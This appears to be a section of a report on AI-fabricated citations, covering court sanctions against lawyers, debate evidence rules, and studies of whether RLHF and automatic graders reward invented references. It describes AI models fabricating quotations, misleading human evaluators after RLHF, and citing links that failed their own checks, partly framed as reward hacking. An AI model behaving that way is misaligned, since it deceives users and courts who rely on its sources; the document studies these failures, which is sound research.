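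The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania made the same distinction in January 2026 and fined only the New York lawyer who had drafted the filing. eDiscovery Today's *Case Citation Hallucinations Lead to Different Sanctions for Each Lawyer* (2026) reports that the New York lawyer blamed the schedule and fired a law clerk, while local counsel promptly admitted the error. The court still made local counsel send the decision to a local bar association, as a reminder that local counsel have their own duty under Rule 11.

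Relying on local counsel also doesn't excuse a lawyer for a false citation. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes a decision about a lawyer with nearly 40 years' experience who said that he mainly did business work and relied on local counsel to manage filings. The court answered that any first-year law student knows to check that a case supports the point it is cited for.

### The lawyers on the other side

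Some judges also blame the opponent for not noticing. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* describes several such decisions. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeals court sanctioned a lawyer for fabricated quotations, but it refused to award legal fees to the other side, which seemed to have learned of the fabrications only from the court. In *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minnesota court called it "troubling" that a lawyer hadn't checked an opponent's citations. It imposed no sanction, because that lawyer had cited no invented cases. In *Tom Withers, III v. City of Aberdeen*, a federal court in Mississippi ordered the lawyers on both sides to explain why it should not sanction them over hallucinated citations.

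A dispute over custody of a dog had the harshest result. One side's lawyer cited two invented cases in a letter. The other side's lawyer didn't object, and later included both cases in an order she drafted for the judge, who signed it. Her client appealed because the order relied on fake cases. The appeals court agreed that this was an error, but held that the client had lost the right to challenge it.

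Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, calls it a "slippery slope" to sanction lawyers whose own filings are accurate. The objection is sound for *Nuvola*, where the lawyer had not vouched for anything. It has less force in the dog case, because the lawyer had put the citations in an order she drafted. The appeals court blamed her for submitting it unchecked, and anyone who files a document ordinarily has a duty to check it.

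It is reasonable to expect opponents in court to check citations, because they have the strongest motive to find a mistake. Debate relies on the same motive. But a debater who misses a false citation loses one round at most, while in court the citation may end up in a ruling that binds people if the judge misses it too. The *Nuvola* court objected to being "the last line of defense" against fictional cases.

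### Corrections that did not correct

A lawyer who learns of a false quotation can repair it only by reading the source. In *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers*, a personal injury case in Louisiana, the plaintiff's lawyer used Claude to write a brief and gave the draft to a law clerk, who found hallucinated quotations. The lawyer asked Claude to correct the errors and filed the second version without reading it. In an order of May 18, 2026, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026), Judge Jerry Edwards wrote that "Claude just made up more stuff". *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that Edwards had found seven quotations that were either absent from the cited decisions or misrepresented them.

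This lawyer was more at fault than the one in the opening example, because the clerk had warned him about this very brief. Edwards wrote that the lawyer "affirmatively knew the risks". Under the libel standard, the clerk's discovery would be an obvious reason to distrust the informant, so a court could find the lawyer reckless. His stated belief that the new version was accurate would count against that finding. The candor rule would probably still not apply, because he didn't know the new quotations were false.

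The request was likely to fail because a model that doesn't have the court opinion in its prompt and can't look it up will only write another plausible quotation when told that one is false. The lawyer now plans to have "a human with a law degree" check every citation before filing.

A lawyer in Delaware filed a correction whose flaws were harder to spot. *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* (Will, 2026), an order demanding an explanation, describes how, on January 27, 2026, the defendants pointed out fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions in the plaintiffs' brief. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer filed a corrected version that removed quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. It still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil* for the idea that the financial interests of fiduciaries (people who manage something on others' behalf) usually align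 with those of the organizations they serve. That idea doesn't appear in *Perconti*, which is about using company money for personal benefit.

Removing the quotation marks dropped the false claim that the wording was exact but kept the claim that the source supported the point, which was also false. It also meant that a string match could no longer detect the error.

The lawyer then insisted that the cases were real and supported the argument, and complained that the other side should have discussed the errors with him before telling the court. Will replied that there is nothing to negotiate when a lawyer submits false citations. She also rejected his explanation that a paralegal had missed the errors. A lawyer can't meet the duty to check by relying on a paralegal, she held, "much less on an artificial intelligence program".

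Delaware's Rule 11 also makes a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless circumstances are exceptional. Will sanctioned the lawyer but not the firm. Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026) reports that she faulted him for a lack of care. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the firm was not sanctioned because it required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees. The lawyer chaired its AI subcommittee. Sparing a firm whose partner ignored a sensible rule is fair, but excusing firms because they have written policies could also reward them for paperwork. A better test would be whether anyone at the firm checks that lawyers follow the policy.

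### Candor after discovery

In *Fletcher*, the lawyer's answers to the court made her position worse. She first said she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". The Fifth Circuit asked which ones, and she named six services. The judges checked the case summaries on three of them and found none of the false quotations. A fourth, Google Scholar, has no summaries, and the other two are generative AI products. Her explanation also couldn't account for the false quotation from the opponent's brief, which isn't a case. Elrod concluded that the lawyer had used AI for much or all of the brief, had taken no steps to verify it, and had then been evasive and misleading.

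Elrod wrote that the court would likely have imposed a lesser sanction if the lawyer had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. Under an earlier decision of the same court, a warning may be enough for a lawyer who made an unintentional first mistake and has already apologized. This lawyer did not fit that description, both because she was dishonest and because a lower court had sanctioned her for reckless conduct the year before.

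Two lawyers before the Ninth Circuit blamed invented cases on typing errors and repeatedly denied using AI. ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions* quotes the court's finding that they "knowingly or recklessly made false statements" at every later step. In another case, lawyers claimed that a law clerk had mistakenly filed an earlier version of a brief. Barago (2026), in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street*, reports that the court called this a "blame game". A federal prosecutor gave a similar excuse, and the Justice Department's misconduct office found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candor, according to Brinsa. But the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware also ordered a lawyer who had disclosed his own AI errors to explain why it should not sanction him, and held a hearing in August 2026.

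Courts consider whether a lawyer was careful enough when deciding if the lawyer broke the rules, and whether the lawyer was honest when deciding how severe the sanction should be. If a lawyer carelessly submits a false quotation and then lies about it, the mistake becomes a knowing falsehood.

### Rules written for AI

For its 2026 national tournament, the National Speech & Debate Association adopted a rule on generative AI. Debaters may use it to find articles, ideas and sources, but they should not cite it as a source, and they must be able to produce the original of anything they quote or paraphrase. In speech contests that require original writing, students may not quote or paraphrase AI text directly, except to illustrate a speech about AI. The debate rule mostly extends the existing ban on non-existent evidence to AI. It doesn't require debaters to disclose that they used AI.

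The Fifth Circuit considered a disclosure rule and rejected it. The proposal, which the court published for comment in 2024, would have required everyone filing a document to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had checked the AI-generated text for accuracy. Many of the thirteen judges, professors and lawyers who commented argued that existing rules already required accurate filings. The court agreed and posted a reminder on its website instead. In *Fletcher*, Elrod still thought the existing rules "well equipped" for such cases.

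The court was probably right about lawyers' duties. The lawyer in *Precision* misled a judge with shortened quotations in 2000, long before chatbots, so a rule about AI would not have applied to her. Ordinary research software also includes AI features, which makes it hard to certify that nobody used AI. But a certificate might have made careless lawyers easier to discipline, because a lawyer who signs a statement that a human checked the text, when nobody did, has made a knowingly false statement as well as a careless one.

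In late May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court amended the state's court rules to require filers to verify, without asking them about AI, that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", as UNC Law Library quotes the rule. This wording covers human mistakes too. It clearly applies to invented cases, but less clearly to a real case cited with the right volume and page number that doesn't support the argument, as in the corrected Delaware brief.

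### Should developers share the blame?

In all these cases the courts sanctioned people who used AI, not the companies that made it. Yet Elrod attributes the tendency to fabricate to "the training and structures of AI programs", which only developers control. Developers can also prevent some errors with little effort by making a chatbot copy text directly from its source, a change users can't make themselves. Anthropic's citation feature copies quotations from the supplied document, and Szeider's program copied references from a database without altering any details.

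Elrod also quotes the legal scholar Jane Bambauer, who argues that hallucinations become "all the more insidious and harder to guard against" as models improve. If a chatbot is right 99 times, its user will naturally check less carefully the hundredth time. This matters most for people who represent themselves, who make up the majority in Charlotin's database and may not know how to look up a case.

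The main argument against blaming developers is that the person filing a document can check it, usually in minutes, while the developer doesn't know that anyone intends to file it. Also, only the signer has made a promise to the court. Sharing the blame could give another excuse to lawyers, who have already tried blaming clerks, paralegals and databases.

These arguments justify holding the signer fully responsible for the filing, but they don't show that the developer did nothing wrong. A no-fault rule like the debate codes' would make the developer liable for every false sentence its model produced, which could lead it to stop its models from answering legal questions. A rule against knowing falsehood would almost never apply, because nobody at the company has seen the quotation. Of the four standards, reasonable care is the most workable. Liability would then depend on whether the company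 had used the known, affordable ways to prevent false quotations and had described the remaining risk honestly. A company that sells a legal research tool by promising verified citations should also have to keep that promise.

### Does misrepresentation require intent?

Some people would object to calling anything a model writes a "misrepresentation", because the word suggests an attempt to deceive. A model that predicts likely words may have no such aim, and calling its errors lies would imply that the model knew they were false, which nobody has shown.

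But the debate codes and the courts both use such words without requiring intent. In *Lexos*, Robinson wrote that all five lawyers had signed briefs containing "misrepresented legal authority", although four of them didn't know ChatGPT was involved and the fifth hadn't meant to deceive the court. "Misrepresented" described a mismatch between the briefs and the cases, so it also fits the chatbot's false quotation in the opening example.

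Intent matters more for deciding what to do about the error. If a model misquotes a report because the report wasn't in its prompt, supplying the text may solve the problem. If the text was there and the model changed it anyway, the developer has to look for another cause. Researchers can separate these cases by recording what information the model had, without settling whether it has intentions. Rao and colleagues found that GPT-5 nano kept proposing links that had failed its own test, which would look like recklessness in a person. Because the model had the test result and cited the link regardless, a developer can conclude that a better testing tool won't fix the problem.

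## What rewards distortion

A stronger quotation wins more arguments than a weaker one, and the other side has to spend time finding out whether it is accurate. An advocate who cares only about winning therefore gains from distortion whenever

gain if nobody notices > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose a debate team wins 50% of its rounds with an accurate quotation about the invented drug, and 60% with a misleading one that nobody notices. The misleading quotation gains the team 0.10 wins per round. If the opponent notices, the team loses a round it would otherwise have had a 60% chance of winning. Disqualification might also deprive it of two wins later in the tournament. The table uses the same gain for three kinds of misrepresentation.

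| What the team does | If the opponent catches it | Penalty in wins | Pays if the chance of detection is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes "not" from the card | Loses the round and is disqualified | 2.60 | 4% |
| Presents a view that the author rejects as the author's own | Loses the round | 0.60 | 17% |
| Reads out the two days saved but skips the age limit, which is on the card | The judge trusts the team less, and its chance of winning falls to 45% | 0.15 | 67% |

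The numbers are invented, but their order follows from the penalties in the National Speech & Debate Association's rules. Skipping the age limit isn't a violation, so the opponent can only argue about it. A calculating debater would therefore leave the card's text unchanged and choose carefully which words to read.

Most of the lawyers in the AI cases saved time by not checking their citations, and don't seem to have planned to mislead anyone. If checking 20 citations takes three hours at $400 an hour, skipping the check saves $1,200. If the fine is $5,000, skipping the check pays unless the chance of filing a false citation and being caught is above 24%. Fines of this size are therefore a weak deterrent by themselves. Damage to a lawyer's reputation probably matters more, and if it brought the total cost to $100,000, the threshold would fall to 1.2%.

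### Why a winning team lets doubtful evidence pass

The chance of detection also depends on whether the opponent wants to make a formal accusation. Under the National Speech & Debate Association's rules, a formal challenge ends the round, and a team that fails to prove the violation loses. Let *q* be the team's chance of proving the violation and *w* its chance of winning if it doesn't challenge. A team that challenges wins with probability *q*, so it gains only if

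q > w

Suppose a team is 70% sure it can prove a distortion. If it already has an 80% chance of winning, a challenge would lower that to 70%, so it should not challenge. A team with a 30% chance of winning should challenge on the same evidence.

This protects the debaters who have the most reason to cheat. A team that expects to lose gives up little by getting caught, while its opponent, who expects to win, needs near-certain proof to make a challenge worthwhile. Opponents will still challenge a deleted "not", because anyone with the source can prove it. Doubtful cases, such as an omission that may or may not change the author's conclusion, are more likely to go unpunished.

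In return, the rule prevents a flood of accusations. If a failed challenge had no cost and the round simply resumed, the challenger's chance of winning would be

q + (1 − q) × w

This is higher than *w* whenever *q* is above zero and the team isn't already certain to win. A team with an 80% chance of winning and only a 5% chance of proving a violation would raise its chances to 81% by challenging, so teams would have reason to challenge every card that looked slightly odd. Under the actual rule, a team with a 5% chance of proof gains from challenging only if it is otherwise almost certain to lose.

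Teams can also attack evidence informally, as an ordinary argument, without risking the round. This is safer for the favorite, but the worst result for the team that read the evidence is a less persuasive card. A team may also make its first formal allegation after the round. The penalty for failing is again a loss, which makes no difference to a team that knows it has already lost. Eagan similarly noticed as a coach that debaters tend to remember the educational purpose of debate when they feel they are losing.

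### How training can reward the look of evidence

Developers train chatbots partly on human preferences, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training adjusts the chatbot to get higher scores from the reward model. If the raters don't open the sources, they can't detect an invented citation, so it scores as well as a real one. Training then rewards inventing citations if citations raise the score at all.

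Ordinary users seem to prefer answers with more citations, even when the citations are irrelevant. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people comparing two anonymous chatbots with web search, and answers with more citations won more often. In a sample of about 800 conversations, a model checked whether each cited page supported its claim. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273. For either kind, a one-unit increase on the study's standardized scale would turn an even contest into roughly a 57% chance of winning. The similar coefficients suggest that voters hardly distinguished between the two kinds. They don't prove that irrelevant citations won votes, because these are correlations and a long, thorough answer may contain more citations of both kinds.

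Researchers who compared answers about scientific literature voted differently, preferring relevant citations that supported the text, according to *SciArena* (2025). Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalyzed 12,249 of these comparisons, whose raters had access to the cited papers. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while one that spread its citations over more sources was 1.8 points more likely. Because the analysis held the variety of sources constant, the lower win rate for answers with more citations may partly reflect a dislike of answers that cite the same few papers repeatedly.

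Hou and colleagues also gave the comparisons to four models, none of which could open the sources. The same difference in variety raised an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 points with all four models, compared with 1.8 points with the researchers. The models differed in how they treated extra citations, and Skywork, the only one trained specifically as a reward model, penalized them by 12.8 points. Whether training on preferences rewards longer lists of citations therefore depends on who does the rating and what they can check.

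An automatic grader can reward citations without checking them. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, built one that used only surface features, such as the number of citations and whether the journal names looked plausible. It compared answers from a base model, which has learned only to predict text, with answers from the finished version of the same model. It rated the finished model's answer higher in 85.8% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, that share fell to 51.6%, close to chance, so the higher ratings came mostly from the number of citations. The grader was a demonstration and doesn't show how any company grades its models.

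Tests can reward invention even when they have nothing to do with citations. Kalai and others (2025), whose argument Naboulsi summarizes, blame scoring rules that favor a confident guess over an admission of ignorance. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct reference and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". If a model has a 5% chance of remembering each reference, 100 guesses would earn five points on average and produce about 95 false references, while declining to answer would earn nothing. Like a debate challenge that carries no penalty, a guess can only help. If each wrong answer lost a point, guessing would be worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 50%.

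In Topaz and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 4.8 invented the fewest references, but it declined over half the requests and could have answered at most 38% of the total correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 got 54.6% fully correct. A leaderboard that counted only correct references would place Opus 4.6 first, even though Opus 4.8 invented fewer.

### What experiments on training have found

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that human feedback can teach a model to mislead. In one experiment, a small model, Llama-2-7B, had to choose between two answers to a question about a long text and argue for its choice. Human evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right. After the model was trained with a reward model based on general chatbot preferences, evaluators approved 9.4 percentage points more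 of its answers, but its accuracy barely changed. They accepted 70.2% of its wrong answers, up from 46.7% before the training.

The model had invented evidence before this training, but evaluators found the later inventions more convincing. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer backed by made-up figures, commenting that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The model also picked fragments of the real text that seemed to support wrong answers, and these could fool even evaluators who checked them.

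A later review of the code, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found that the program had cut the texts so short that the model couldn't have found the answers to about 86–88% of the questions. The reward model received none of the text. With no way to learn which answers were right, the model could improve its score only by sounding persuasive.

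The reviewers repeated this experiment with full texts, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, along with the reward. When they cut the texts again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, as it had in the original experiment. So missing text can't fully explain the first result. The reviewers tested only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human evaluations. They still consider the risk plausible, but the 2024 figures are poor evidence of how much ordinary training misleads people.

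Naboulsi studied citations directly, using 900 questions and twelve open models without a search tool. The twelve were four versions of each of three base models, saved at successive stages of training. Asking for at least two academic citations raised the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation from 34.2% to 73.7% in the models with further training. In the base models the share fell from 9.0% to 0.8%, mostly because they stopped citing. When the prompt asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources, the share in the trained models was 45.5%, so length explains only part of the increase. Only about 78% of the citations that the model judge labeled as fabricated actually were, so the differences are more reliable than the rates.

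One would expect this if training had rewarded models for looking well sourced. But a model that had only learned to follow instructions would also produce two citations when asked for two, whether or not it can supply real ones. Naboulsi's answer to the question in the title is "possibly, but not proven".

Most of the increase came before the models were trained on human preferences, which also counts against preferences as the main cause, though they may have made the problem worse. After the first stage of further training, in which a model imitates example answers, the odds of fabrication were ten times as high as in the base models. They rose to 17 times as high after the next stage, which uses preferences, and did not rise further in the last stage.

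### Readers who trust citations without opening them

Readers give writers some of the same incentives as raters do. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot questions and rate their trust in its answers from 1 to 10. Each person saw answers with zero, one or five citations, which were either relevant or taken at random from other people's questions. Citations raised trust, and one raised it as much as five. Miroyan and colleagues' voters preferred longer lists of citations, perhaps because they saw two answers side by side, while each of Ding and colleagues' participants always saw the same number of citations.

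People trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. According to the abstract, even random citations raised trust, but the only direct comparison with uncited answers that the paper describes uses answers whose random citations people had checked. Those answers scored 7.55 on average and uncited answers scored 7.73, which is no real difference. A bad citation may therefore raise trust in a chatbot's answer only until someone checks it.

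Few people check citations. Ding and colleagues' participants checked them on 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and a check meant only hovering over a number to see the web address. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) reports a smaller study in which 12 students judged the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Even with that task, the students clicked on at most about 12% of references, and their average satisfaction with most of the chatbots was above 4 out of 5.

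People check even less in ordinary use. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the web browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. Only about 1% of visits to a results page with an AI summary led to a click on a source it cited. The study counted only the first three sources in each summary, so the true figure may be slightly higher.

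Experts who are supposed to check references often don't do so thoroughly. In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they didn't, and 24 had never suspected a submission of containing fake references.

Chatbots meet the condition for distortion because the chance of detection and the penalty are both small. If 1,000 people see a false citation and 1% open it, ten of them could notice the problem. In debate, a team can lose the round if one opponent notices. A reader who catches a chatbot can usually do little more than stop trusting it, and the 990 people who didn't open the citation won't hear about it.

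### Pages written to be cited

Publishers have their own reason to care about citations in AI answers. Chapekis and colleagues found that people clicked on a search result in 15% of visits to pages without an AI summary, but only 8% with one. The summaries may not have caused the difference, but a company that expects fewer visitors will want its message to appear in the summary. Marketers call efforts to get it there "generative engine optimization".

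The maker of the invented drug could put "Patients went home two days sooner" in its own short paragraph, where a search system can easily extract it, and mention the age limit further down. A chatbot might then quote the company's page exactly and cite it correctly. Someone checking the answer against that page would find nothing wrong unless they read as far as the age limit. If the company left the limit out altogether, they would have to read the trial report to find the problem.

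There is better evidence that companies have an opportunity to influence what AI systems cite than that they use it. Seo and colleagues found that company pages made up about 21% of citations, with little variation among the ten models. They chose subjects in which companies have something to sell, so the share may be lower for other questions. It also doesn't show that companies designed the pages for AI systems, since a manufacturer's manual may be the best source on its product. According to *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), a study of brand visibility in AI search, citations depend on how each search engine selects sources as well as on the quality of the page. A publisher can therefore gain by learning what each engine selects, even if the page becomes no more accurate.

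User preferences could add to the problem. In Miroyan and colleagues' study, voters slightly favored answers that cited social media and community blogs, and slightly disfavored those that cited Wikipedia, perhaps because its articles were too general or out of date for many of the questions. But a chatbot trained on these votes could still learn to cite the kinds of pages that anyone with something to sell can write.

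### Incentive or inability

A model may produce a false citation because something rewarded it for doing so, or because it couldn't find the source or copy it correctly. Some of the errors in earlier sections fit one explanation better than the other.

| Error | Likelier explanation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the wrong page for an exact quotation, as NotebookLM often did | Inability | A wrong page number looks no better than the right one |
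| Inventing a reference without a search tool | Both | The model can't look the reference up, but it could decline |
| Citing a passage for a claim made from memory | Possibly incentive | The citation makes the claim look sourced |
| Changing "may" to "should" when the guideline is in the prompt | Possibly incentive | The model has the right word, and firmer advice may seem more useful |

The direction of a model's errors is one clue to whether a reward caused them. Careless copying should strengthen recommendations about as often as it weakens them, while an incentive to sound helpful should mostly strengthen them. Zhang and colleagues found 40 strengthened recommendations among Claude Opus 5's claims, but a fair test would also need to count the weakened ones. Even a clear tendency to strengthen recommendations wouldn't prove that a reward caused it, because a model could have learned it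 from overstated text on the web.

Another test is to remove a possible obstacle to accurate citation. If a model stops inventing references once it can search a database, inability was at least part of the cause. If it still misstates a document in its prompt, poor retrieval isn't the cause. Seo and colleagues attribute most of the variation in citation quality to the companies' search systems, because models from the same company had similar results. But those models probably also share training methods, which could also explain the similarity. Giving every model the same pages would separate the two explanations. Zhang and colleagues did this with medical guidelines and still found large differences between models, so search can't explain all of the variation.

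When Naboulsi's prompt stated that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, the share of answers with any citation fell from 67.7% to 31.9%, so many of the citations were avoidable. Naboulsi also trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of one small model. It scored 0.886 at separating the model's invented citations from its real ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model therefore had some information that a better incentive might have taught it to use, though this doesn't show that it knew which citations were false.

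To test whether inability or an incentive explained the fabrication, Naboulsi compared questions about obscure but real sources with questions that had no correct source. The models could rarely answer either kind, so if inability were the cause, they should behave similarly on both. If an incentive were the cause, Naboulsi expected fabrication to rise especially steeply on the obscure sources as training progressed. That didn't happen with the twelve models, or with three more that Naboulsi added. The result counts against a narrow incentive to bluff on obscure questions, but a general incentive to cite could have raised fabrication on both kinds.

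None of these tests changes the reward, which Naboulsi considers the necessary next step. A researcher could train two copies of the same model on the same questions, one with a grader that counts citations and the other with a grader that opens the cited sources. Neither copy would have a search tool in the final test. If the first copy invented far more references than the second, the grading would explain the difference. If both invented them equally often, the cause would have to be something they share, such as gaps in what they remember or a habit of producing citations when asked.

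## How faithful citation can be enforced

Penalties discourage distortion only if somebody notices it and punishes it. Debate judges can do this within minutes, because the evidence and its source are usually at hand. Courts take months and have far more freedom in choosing the penalty. Developers can also build systems that can't make certain errors.

### How debate judges settle a challenge

A debater who makes a formal allegation during a round must clearly state that it is formal and name the violation. The judge then stops the round, examines the evidence and decides the winner solely on whether the violation occurred. If there are several judges, each decides without consulting the others, and the majority decides the outcome. *District-Specific Reminders*, a tournament handout that reprints the National Speech & Debate Association's rules, includes the penalties below.

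| Violation | Penalty | Can a team stop the round over it? |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete citation, unclear marking of the words read, or use of private correspondence | The judge may disregard the evidence, give it less weight, count the violation in the decision, or do nothing | No |
| Straw argument, or an ellipsis that isn't in the original | Loss and zero speaker points | No |
| Clipping | Loss and zero speaker points | Yes |
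| Distortion or non-existent evidence | Loss and disqualification | Yes |

In serious cases, the association's national office can also notify the student's school, take away competition points or revoke membership.

A coach who wants to appeal, or to make a first allegation after the round, must give notice within 20 minutes and submit the complaint in writing within another 10. If officials think it has merit, the accused team has 20 minutes to answer with evidence. The national office makes the final decision on disqualifications, and the tournament can hold at most one more round while it decides. Officials never rerun a round, and results from before the disputed round stand, so a team that lost to the same false card earlier gets no remedy.

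These deadlines are realistic because the judge mostly has to compare two texts and doesn't have to find out why they differ, which is what courts often spend most of their time on.

### From a reminder to a lost case

A federal judge who suspects false citations usually starts with a show-cause order, which describes the conduct and gives the lawyer a chance to explain it. Rule 11 limits any sanction to what is needed to deter the lawyer, and others in a similar position, from repeating the conduct, which leaves judges a wide range of possible sanctions. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* and *Oozing Into the Courts*, two roundups of decisions, describe these cases from 2026.

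| Case | What the court found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Daghra v. Hinkley* | A government lawyer cited a case that doesn't exist | A warning |
| *In re Rosslyn2016* | Motions contained invented quotations and authorities | $29,877 in legal fees and six hours of training |
| *Whiting v. City of Athens* | Appeal briefs cited fake cases and misrepresented the record | $15,000 from each lawyer, over $30,000 in fees, and a referral for possible discipline |
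| *Rivera v. Triad Properties* | Court papers contained fabricated citations | Three-month suspension from one federal court, removal from the case, and over $47,000 in fees |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* | Briefs appeared to cite invented authorities and broke several other rules | Claims dismissed for good, a $15,500 penalty, and over $94,000 in fees |

The heaviest sanctions tend to follow repeated violations or a refusal to admit them. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026), Failla, a federal judge in New York, describes a lawyer who did both. He represented Affable, one of many defendants in a trademark suit, and filed a brief in which 14 of about 60 cited cases didn't exist. A lawyer for another defendant sent him a list of the errors and asked him to withdraw the brief, but he instead asked that lawyer to check his next draft.

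Judge Failla then ordered him to show cause. His response compared lawyers to the scribes of ancient Assyria. It also attributed a quotation to *Mata v. Avianca* that came from an article about the case. While waiting for the hearing, he filed a proposed reply brief that cited another nonexistent case.

Before ending a case as a sanction, courts in that circuit consider five things: whether the lawyer acted in bad faith, how much harm the conduct did, whether it was part of a pattern, whether and when the lawyer corrected it, and whether it is likely to happen again. Failla found against the lawyer on all five. On bad faith, she concluded that he either knew his use of AI was likely to produce false citations or deliberately avoided finding out. She entered a default judgment, so Affable lost without a ruling on its arguments. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*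 reports a later award of nearly $39,000 in fees to the lawyers who had uncovered the problem, apparently in the same case.

The default judgment ended a pattern that warnings hadn't stopped, but it mainly hurt a client who hadn't written the briefs. Failla relied on an established rule that a lawyer's actions bind the client. A suspension would have penalized the lawyer more directly, but it wouldn't have compensated the other parties for their lost time.

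The Supreme Court of Ohio suspended a Cleveland lawyer indefinitely on November 24, 2026. According to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026), she had cited four nonexistent cases in a federal lawsuit. When the federal court asked for copies, she sent 1,395 pages of case law that didn't include them. At a contempt hearing she offered three other cases with similar names or details, and admitted only under questioning that she had used AI and couldn't find the originals. The federal court ordered her to pay $7,500. She agreed to pay $250 a month, but hadn't made a payment by her disciplinary hearing in March 2026. The suspension covered five client matters, one of which had led to a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her, so we can't tell from it how severely the court would have punished the four invented cases alone.

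At the other extreme, a federal appeals court in July responded to alleged AI fabrications only by reminding lawyers in general to be careful. *In re Romero* (Scudder, 2026) concerned how much interest a bankrupt homeowner owed a company that had bought his unpaid property taxes. More than three months after the oral argument, the homeowner alleged that AI had invented quotations in the company's brief. The majority noted that, as the homeowner acknowledged, any errors "did not materially affect the presentation of the appeal", and it upheld the 18% rate the company wanted. Judge Hamilton, who dissented mainly about the interest rate, pointed to "an astonishing number of erroneous and even hallucinated citations" and thought sanctions appropriate.

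The same court had been stricter six weeks earlier, when it imposed a $5,000 sanction for two briefs full of fabricated quotations and cases (Sawicki, 2026, *7th Circ. Fines Deported Migrant's Atty For ChatGPT Misuse*). But in March it had only admonished a former chief immigration judge for two nonexistent cases and a false quotation, because it found her denial of using AI plausible (Bott, 2026, *7th Circ. Scolds Ex-Judge For Citing Fake Cases In Brief*).

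Hamilton's approach is better for deterrence. A false quotation rarely affects the result once someone has caught it, so a court that punishes only the errors that did would excuse most of the ones it finds. Debate judges avoid this problem because they penalize distortion whether or not the false card would have won the round.

### Whether the penalties deter

Cases and sanctions have risen together for most of the time since *Mata*. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) counted 712 decisions worldwide in Charlotin's database by late December 2025, about 90% of them written that year. UIC Law Library counted 367 cases in US federal courts alone in 2025, and more than 220 in the first three months of 2026. The quarterly counts that Robert reports show that cases worldwide have since declined.

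The rise doesn't prove that penalties failed. Suppose lawyers file 1,000 AI-drafted briefs in one year and 10,000 the next, and sanctions cut the share with false citations from 4% to 2%. The number of bad briefs would still grow from 40 to 200. Judges may also have become better at spotting false citations. The recent fall is just as ambiguous, since better tools could have caused it without any sanctions.

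Judges also see only the people whom earlier penalties didn't deter. In a bankruptcy decision quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy in July 2025, a lawyer claimed not to know that ChatGPT invents cases. The judge took this as evidence that earlier, lighter sanctions had been "insufficient to deter the conduct". But a lawyer who hasn't heard of the problem won't have heard of the fines either, and larger fines would help only if they attracted more attention. Deterrence failed more clearly in *Flycatcher*, where Failla had warned the lawyer personally.

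Professional penalties don't apply to most of the people in the database, who represent themselves and have no license to lose. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found at least 13 cases in New York's state courts over about a year. Six involved people without lawyers, and judges weren't imposing large fines on them. That is reasonable, since many people without lawyers may have no other way to do legal research. Better tools would probably help them more than bigger fines. Hicks describes one that connects a chatbot to Free Law Project's collection of court records, so it can look up cases instead of guessing.

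To measure deterrence, researchers would have to sample the filings. They could run a citation lookup on every brief filed in one court in the several months before and after a well-publicized sanction, then compare the change with that in courts without such a sanction. The resulting error rate wouldn't depend on judges noticing the errors, but the lookup would catch invented cases much more reliably than misstated ones.

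### What software can prevent

A model has no license or reputation to lose, but a developer can control what it can write. The table compares five methods.

| Method | What it can prevent | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Software copies the quotation or reference | Altered words and invented details | The wrong source, or a misleading excerpt |
| The model points to numbered sentences | Altered words and cuts in mid-sentence | Leaving out a neighboring sentence |
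| A program checks quotations before the user sees them | Invented and altered quotations | Exact quotations that don't support the claim |
| The system searches again for better evidence | Claims with too little support | Contrary evidence that nobody looked for |
| Training rewards good citations | The faults that the reward detects | The faults that it misses |

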